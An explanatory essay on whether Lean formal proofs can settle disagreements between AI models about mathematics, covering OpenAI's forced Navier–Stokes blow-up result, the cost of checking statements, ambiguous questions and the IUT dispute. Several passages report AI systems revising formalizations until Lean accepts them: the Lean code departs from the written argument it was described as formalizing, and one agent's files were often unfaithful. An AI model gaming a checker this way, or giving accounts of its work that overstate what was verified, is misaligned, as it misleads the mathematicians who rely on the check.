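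An objection to OpenAI's definition of property (T) doesn't affect this example. Mathematicians have long known that Anthropic's first group has the property, and it appears in a standard textbook on the subject. The two groups also share a subgroup large enough that if one group has property (T), so does the other.

The agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is stronger evidence here than the same answer given twice, because each company supplies different groups and a separate proof. If one proof contained a mistake, the other could still be correct. Even if Anthropic's model had known about OpenAI's result, which would make its answer less independent, people could still check its proof without trusting OpenAI's. All three constructions use Fourier analysis to replace a commutative group with a probability space. An error in that step would affect all of them, but the technique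 is standard and much older than any of these models.

The agreement doesn't cover everything OpenAI proved. Zhou and Anthropic each give one pair of groups, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Zhou's pair doesn't confirm the infinite list. If OpenAI's definition were too weak, Connes's conjecture would still be false, but Popa's question might be open again.

### Blow-up with an external force

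The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν Δu − ∇p + f        ∇·u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f an external force such as stirring. Mathematicians have worked since the 1930s on whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

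OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI had proved that blow-up can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company used 10,000 AI agents.

The theorem concerns the equations with forcing, so the proof can use a force f chosen to help the flow blow up. The theorem doesn't establish whether a flow can blow up without a force (f = 0). The Clay Institute's official description allows a proof of breakdown to include a force, provided that the force is smooth and well behaved, while a proof that flows always stay smooth has to cover only f = 0.

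News reports didn't always make the difference clear. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* opens by describing a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations are "fatally flawed". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published documents made a narrower claim than the announcement.

Suppose one model's answer is that smooth flows can blow up, and another's is that OpenAI's proof leaves this open. Both are right if the first answer refers to flows with a force and the second to flows without one. OpenAI's Lean proof can't be used to decide between them, and anyone reading the formal statement should first check for the force term, f.

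### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues instead object that the Lean proof provides no assurance that OpenAI's written proof is correct, because the two proofs use different arguments. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

Their main example comes from Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, which you can picture as a square with its opposite edges glued together. F is a smooth function with an average of 0, and N takes the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma bounds the size of the solution φ and its derivatives in terms of F. Writing ‖φ‖ₘ for the largest value reached by φ or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

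```
Paper:  ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. Lean's version requires control over one more derivative of F, so it is strictly weaker than the paper's.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in the proofs. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a number that can be very small, which may enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Each additional derivative of F offsets one such factor. With four additional derivatives, one offsets the enlargement and the other three limit each wave to a size of at most about 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum of these bounds over all frequencies is finite, because in two dimensions any power greater than 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses five additional derivatives and sums 1/(1 + |k|)⁴.

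The paper's calculation seems to be correct, since the third power is enough, but Lean hasn't checked this step of the written proof. Several other theorems in OpenAI's code also use five derivatives where the paper uses four.

A second example comes from a proof that two solutions of the problem OpenAI constructed have the same velocity. The paper bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends on how large the difference between their velocities is in a certain region. Lean's bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies, which makes the two bounds hard to compare. Lean's bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

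The arguments differ too. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that relate pressure to velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which is why its bound has the additional term. The simpler fact was presumably easier for the AI system to formalize.

Bastounis and colleagues blame a method similar to the one they criticize in Meta's textbook project, in which an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation would fail, which gives the system an incentive to abandon that proof.

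Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper's lemma with the Lean theorem that seemed closest to it, so the mismatch partly depends on their choice of theorem. They also told GPT-6 Astra they were concerned about the translation before asking it to look for discrepancies, which may have encouraged it to find some. But they quote both versions and explain the differences in detail, so others can check the comparison. They expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but their examination of that proof is only preliminary.

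OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied. It has a partial defense, because it promised formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers and didn't mention the arguments. If "results" means the main theorems, the code could fit that description without following the papers' arguments. But a lemma is also a result, and in its August announcement OpenAI had said of its ten earlier proofs that the model formalized each "argument". Readers of that announcement could reasonably expect the Navier–Stokes code to follow the paper.

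### What a mismatch changes

If the formal theorem differs from the disputed claim, the Lean proof may not settle the dispute, which is why Nielsen's objection to the definition of property (T) would matter if it were correct. If the theorem matches the claim but the Lean proof differs from the written one, the theorem is still proved, but the written proof remains uncertified.

Whether OpenAI's Lean proof settles a disagreement between two models depends on the claim in dispute. It settles whether a flow with a force can blow up, but it doesn't settle a dispute over the bound in Lemma 8.6, because the code proves a bound with five derivatives and the models disagree about one with four. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma in a new paper also can't assume that Lean has checked it just because OpenAI's paper comes with a Lean proof.

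Reviewers can therefore have good reason to reject a paper even when its theorem is secure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe such a case, a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture from OpenAI's August results. The conjecture limits how large certain convex shapes can be. The project's files list a complete Lean proof of the main result, yet one of the two reviewers asked for major revisions because several steps in the manuscript were too compressed to verify. The reviewer had no counterexample and didn't claim that the result was false. A Lean proof doesn't resolve this complaint, because the reviewer wanted a proof that people could follow.

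One remedy would be to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and publish that instead. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would then have to check the new translation, which raises the same problem in the other direction. They are right, but the theorem would still be proved in Lean even if the translation contained a mistake, so translating the proof could still be a good way to produce a readable account.

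A Lean proof can also cover only part of a paper. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. The smooth structure determines which functions on the space count as smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers also claim infinitely many. One counterexample refutes the conjecture, so the Lean proof settles any dispute about whether it is true. If two models disagree about whether there are infinitely many counterexamples, someone still has to check the written proofs or formalize the stronger claim.

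## What a formal verdict costs and which questions resist it

To settle a disagreement formally, someone has to state the question in Lean, find a proof, run the check, and read the statement to make sure it matches the original question. AI systems now do most of the first two jobs, and a computer does the third. An expert still has to do the reading, which in some fields now takes more human time than any other step. Some disagreements never reach a formal verdict, however much effort goes into them.

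### Finding the proof

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines, or 12 to 13 lines an hour if a work-year is 2,000 hours. Hales lists the steps by which AI changed this pace. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with a system that needed human help whenever it got stuck. In January 2026, J. Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its model had produced the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 49,000 lines an hour.

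Lines of code are a poor measure of work, because AI systems write far more of them than they need. Math Inc.'s formalization of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions was about 500,000 lines long before pruning cut it to about 200,000. The 11 days are also an incomplete measure, because they count calendar time and not the computing Anthropic paid for.

A similar problem affects a comparison that Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, takes from the mathematician John D. Cook. OpenAI's Lean verification of its Navier–Stokes theorem took about 17 hours. In 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that a person needed about 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Thakker estimates that OpenAI's 166-page paper would once have taken a person 132,800 hours, and concludes that the effort of formalization has fallen by a factor of about 10,000. But 166 pages at 40 hours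 each come to 6,640 hours, so Thakker's figure must assume that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. That may be fair, since research papers skip many steps. Without that assumption, the ratio is about 400, and even this smaller ratio compares a person's hours with the running time of an unknown number of machines.

The effort a formal verdict takes also depends on whether a written proof already exists. According to Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was about 129 pages long and took months to verify. An earlier version contained an error, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired. Anthropic's model therefore had a correct argument to translate. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

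Nobody had such an exposition for the Riemann hypothesis, so the model had to find the mathematics as well as formalize it. The result was 17 million lines of Lean. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) cites Alpöge's estimate that a version for human readers would run past 250,000 pages. When two models disagree about an open conjecture, there is also no exposition to formalize. Reaching a verdict then requires solving the problem, and nobody can estimate in advance how much work that will take.

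### Running the check

The Riemann proof consists of 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked them with the help of Claude Code on 20 November, the day Alpöge released them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the whole proof as a single 61.6-gigabyte export file. The kernel nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche did so in just over 3 minutes on 64.

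Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the Fermat code. Someone who downloads Sutherland's export doesn't have to compile anything, and needs about 100 gigabytes to run comparator or about 50 to run con-leche. That is too much for most laptops, but a person could rent a large enough server for an afternoon. The export also contains no executable code, so a malicious proof can't interfere with the check.

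Some checkers didn't return a verdict at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Another kernel, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five files and accepted them after he raised the limit. The official kernel, which uses a single thread, was still running that evening. In a dispute, the losing side could easily present any of these as a rejection, so it helps to publish the logs, as Sutherland did.

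By the next day the official kernel had accepted the proof too, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, so the extra kernels may protect against something rare, but ruling it out is worth a few minutes of computing.

### Reading the statement

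*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain everything the release claims to prove. The other 175,185 files supply the proofs, and a reader can ignore them. The claim for the Riemann hypothesis is a single sentence from Mathlib: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then s has real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on.

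The release also proves a similar result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the three statements about them are the release's own and not Mathlib's. Two of them rely on the condition that the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. One of these functions shows why:

```
L(s) = ζ(s) · (1 − 2⁻ˢ)
```

The second factor is zero when s is a whole-number multiple of 2πi/ln 2, and all those points have real part 0. If Alpöge or Claude had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", the statement would have been false. In this case the mistake would have come out during the proof, because nobody could have completed it. But even in a statement this short, a reader has to know about these zeros to see why the condition is there.

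Statements that need new definitions take much longer to read. At an assumed rate of 100 lines of definitions an hour, an expert would need 56 hours to check the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, and at least 100 hours for the 10,000 or more behind the proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture. A second reader would double the total hours in each case. By comparison, a kernel checked the entire Riemann proof in minutes.

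The time it takes to read a theorem's statement therefore depends on how many of its concepts experts have already defined and reviewed, and has little to do with the theorem's difficulty. The Riemann statement was quick to read in November because number theorists had defined and reviewed the zeta function years before.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original is slow even for textbook mathematics. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, are formalizing the 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook by Dummit and Foote, and had finished 430 when they published. Extracting the exercises from a scanned book and translating them into Lean took little human effort. Comparing the translations with the originals took the most, since at least two mathematicians had to check each one. Lee and colleagues explain that a statement without a proof is harder to check than it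 looks, because trying to prove a statement often reveals mistakes in it.

In one test, an agent built on GPT-5 kept revising its translations until Lean accepted them. Lean accepted at least part of the translation for 95.5% of the exercises, but an AI judge rated only 51.2% of the agent's files as faithful. Newer models make fewer errors, but people still have to read just as much to find them.

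### Proofs to throw away and definitions to keep

Avigad and colleagues' essay against hasty mass formalization starts from the observation that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. In February 2026, Math Inc. used AI to finish a formal proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and continued with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof to have little lasting value.

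Nobody seriously doubted those theorems, so the code was useful only for what other people could build on it. By contrast, the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was mostly incomprehensible, and Avigad and colleagues now see little doubt about the result mainly because Lean accepted the formal proof. They still call the formal proof a mixed blessing, because a focus on correctness alone may discourage people from trying to understand the solution.

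In most disagreements between models, as in the Navier–Stokes case, someone wants to know which answer is right, so once Lean has accepted a proof, it hardly matters if the proof is ugly or never reused. But if a company rushed out formal versions of whole fields with definitions that no expert had reviewed, anyone who later used those definitions in a dispute would have to review them first or take them on trust. Avigad and colleagues warn that a badly run project could also waste millions of dollars, discourage good research, and set the field back decades.

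### When the library lacks the concepts

Lee and colleagues ran six AI systems on all 1,966 algebra exercises, and for 60 of them no system produced anything that Lean accepted. Of these, 39 come from the more advanced chapters, 10 to 18, where Mathlib lacks some of the concepts. When a definition is missing, the models tend to guess a name for it. Other exercises are about constructing a regular 17-sided polygon with a straightedge and compass. To state one of these in Lean, someone first has to define which drawing steps are permitted.

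A gap in Mathlib is a serious obstacle only if the disputed claim uses the missing concept. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required developing two substantial pieces of modern number theory, Fontaine theory and parts of Barry Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip both, because its statement uses nothing more advanced than powers of whole numbers.

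Just stating the Hodge conjecture formally requires concepts that Mathlib lacks, such as the cycle class map, which links geometric shapes to the algebra used to describe them. An AI system can write definitions for such concepts in a day, but the kernel can't check whether they are the right ones. This obstacle shrinks as Mathlib grows. It will probably last longest in new or unpopular fields, which have the fewest experts to write and review definitions.

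### Questions with more than one answer

Joseph Bertrand published a famous example of an ambiguous question in 1889. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

The answer depends on how you choose the chord:

- If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, it is 1/3. Put one corner of the triangle at the first point, and the chord is longer only if the second point falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
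- If you pick a random distance from the center, it is 1/2, because the chord is longer when it passes within half a radius of the center.
- If you pick a random midpoint inside the circle, it is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in a smaller circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

Three models could give these three answers, each with a Lean proof of its own version of the question. Together, the proofs would show only that "at random" has several meanings, which a probabilist could have pointed out after reading the question. Asking the person who posed it which meaning they intended would take less work.

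Open-ended questions cause a milder problem. One of the algebra exercises asks for the order of every element of the integers modulo 12, which is the number of copies of the element you must add together to reach a multiple of 12. GPT-5 could state this in Lean only by writing the twelve answers into the theorem. Lee and colleagues point out that this spoils the exercise as a test. It does no harm in a dispute, though, because the rival models have already given their answers. If one model gives the order of 8 as 3 and the other gives 4, Lean can confirm that 8 + 8 + 8 is a multiple of 12. But if the task is to find a simple formula or a good explanation, there may be no agreed test to formalize.

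### Models of the world and educated guesses

Suppose a town records 100 cases of flu in one week and 200 in the next. One AI model assumes that the number doubles every week and predicts 800 cases in the fourth week. Another assumes that it rises by 100 a week and predicts 400. Lean would accept both calculations. The disagreement is about how flu spreads, and settling it means waiting two weeks or looking at earlier outbreaks.

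The same is true of much more sophisticated theories. Pagel mentions a candidate quantum theory of gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted in November 2026, after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. If two models disagreed about it, Lean could in principle check whether the theory's equations follow from its assumptions, but not whether they describe gravity correctly.

Mathematicians also judge how likely unproved statements are to be true. Before November 2026, the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis included numerical checks of 12 trillion cases, and almost nobody thought it was false. If one model had put the probability that it was true at 90% and another at 99%, no formal statement would have captured their disagreement. The hypothesis has since been proved, but one outcome is weak evidence about which model had judged the earlier evidence better. Most mathematicians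 also believed the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and both turned out to be false.

### Arguments that may or may not be good enough

People can also disagree about whether a written argument is adequate, but the formal proof may not follow that argument, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes a proof by Renrui Qi about the Laver function. The team that formalized the proof also repaired and refined it. The repairs suggest that a referee could reasonably have called the original incomplete.

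The best-known human dispute of this kind concerns the abc conjecture, which dates from 1985. It applies to positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6, which is less than c. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than r. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many of these triples have c greater than r raised to that exponent.

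This would be easy to state in Lean, so the length of the statement was never the obstacle. Mochizuki's papers became public in August 2012, and the dispute is about whether one step in them works. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, sketches the idea behind his theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory or IUT. Raising numbers to the Nth power is compatible with multiplication but not with addition, and on a logarithmic scale it multiplies a number's size h by N. IUT is supposed to compare the two sides anyway and show that the size hardly changes. If so, there is a constant C such that:

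```
N·h ≤ h + C,   and therefore   h ≤ C / (N − 1)
```

A bound of this kind, for sizes attached to certain curves, leads to the abc conjecture. Mochizuki makes the comparison in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which he derives from Theorem 3.11. Scholze and Stix rejected this step in 2018.

Experts have not settled the matter since. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* takes the majority view that Scholze and Stix showed the argument to be flawed, and describes the remaining believers as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Fesenko, a supporter, replies in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* that 90% of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, which the theory relies on, are in Japan, so a Japanese journal was the natural place to review the papers. If he is right, the people best qualified to judge the proof are mostly the author's colleagues and neighbors, and an outsider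 can't easily tell whether their judgment reflects expertise or loyalty.

Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, disagrees with both sides. Mochizuki's proof has to compare many versions of a certain structure, and Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly established that there is more than one. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there couldn't be more than one.

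### Trying to put IUT into Lean

Two groups are working on a formal version. One, Project LANA, is based at ZEN University in Japan and includes researchers from Utrecht University and the University of Alberta, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026). According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), which summarizes the project's interim report of 17 July 2026, many members still can't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of the same quantity are "tautologically equivalent". The project has suspended judgment because its members don't know whether they have found a gap or failed to understand the theory. They are still working to put the disputed points into a form that someone could translate into Lean.

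Mochizuki's own group has a five-stage plan that begins with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In April 2026 the group was in what he calls the early "skeletal" part of that first stage, and he had not released the code. He considers the logic of the theory simple and cares less about verifying it than about having a precise record that other mathematicians can't misread.

The plan involves reorganizing the theory into "blackboxes", parts that the formal proof uses without looking inside. A proof built this way can show only that the corollary follows if each blackbox works as described. If the disputed content is inside one of them, Lean could accept the proof without giving the critics a reason to change their minds. The proof could still be useful because the critics could name the blackbox they reject.

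A complete Lean proof would settle the dispute in Mochizuki's favor, as long as it followed his argument. It is much harder to see how Lean could settle it against him, because his critics would see a stalled attempt as a sign of a gap in the proof, while his supporters could say that the people formalizing the theory hadn't understood it.

Another proof may soon make the conjecture itself uncontroversial. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and several other famous results in number theory. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), by the next day he had released only the Lean statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof. Daniel Litt noted this and said he expected the proofs shortly. Experts can read the statements before there is a proof to argue over.

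If Lean accepts Alpöge's proof of the abc conjecture, that will settle whether the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012.

### Expert hours for 100 disagreements

A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows where the experts' time would go. Suppose models disagree about 100 questions. AI translates each question into Lean and searches for proofs, and an expert spends half an hour reading each Lean statement. Lean settles 60. An expert then spends 12 hours on each of the other 40, roughly the day and a half that First Proof's referees spent on a solution.

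The reading takes 50 hours and the judging takes 480, for a total of 530. Sending all 100 disagreements straight to experts would take 1,200 hours. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. All figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of computing.

| Case | Hours to read a statement | Settled by Lean | Total reading hours | Total judging hours | All expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
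| Experts only | none | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Short statements | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 480 | 530 |
| Short statements, better prover | 0.5 | 90 | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| Short statements, nearly perfect prover | 0.5 | 98 | 50 | 24 | 74 |
| Long statements | 10 | 60 | 1,000 | 480 | 1,480 |

When statements are short, the disagreements that Lean fails to settle take most of the time. Settling ten more of them saves 120 hours, while halving the reading time saves only 25. Reading takes more time than the unsettled disagreements only when Lean settles at least 96 of the 100 disagreements.

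When each statement takes experts 10 hours to read, reading takes up most of their time, and they spend more time using Lean than they would without it. With 60 disagreements settled, Lean saves expert time only if each statement takes less than 7.2 hours to read. At 100 lines an hour, that is about 720 lines, far fewer than the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would need.

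Disagreements that share definitions take much less time to check. If all 100 concern finite simple groups and rely on the same 5,600 lines, an expert reads those lines once, in 56 hours, and the total for short statements rises from 530 hours to 586. If they come from 100 different fields that each lack definitions, the work done for one doesn't reduce the work for the others.

A better prover also can't help with questions that resist formalization. If 20 of the 40 unsettled disagreements are ambiguous, depend on how the world works, or concern whether an argument is adequate, then even a perfect prover leaves 240 hours of judging and 50 of reading. The 12-hour average is least reliable for these cases. An expert might clear up Bertrand's question about the chord in ten minutes, whereas Project LANA began preparing in the fall of 2023 and still has no verdict on Mochizuki's proof.
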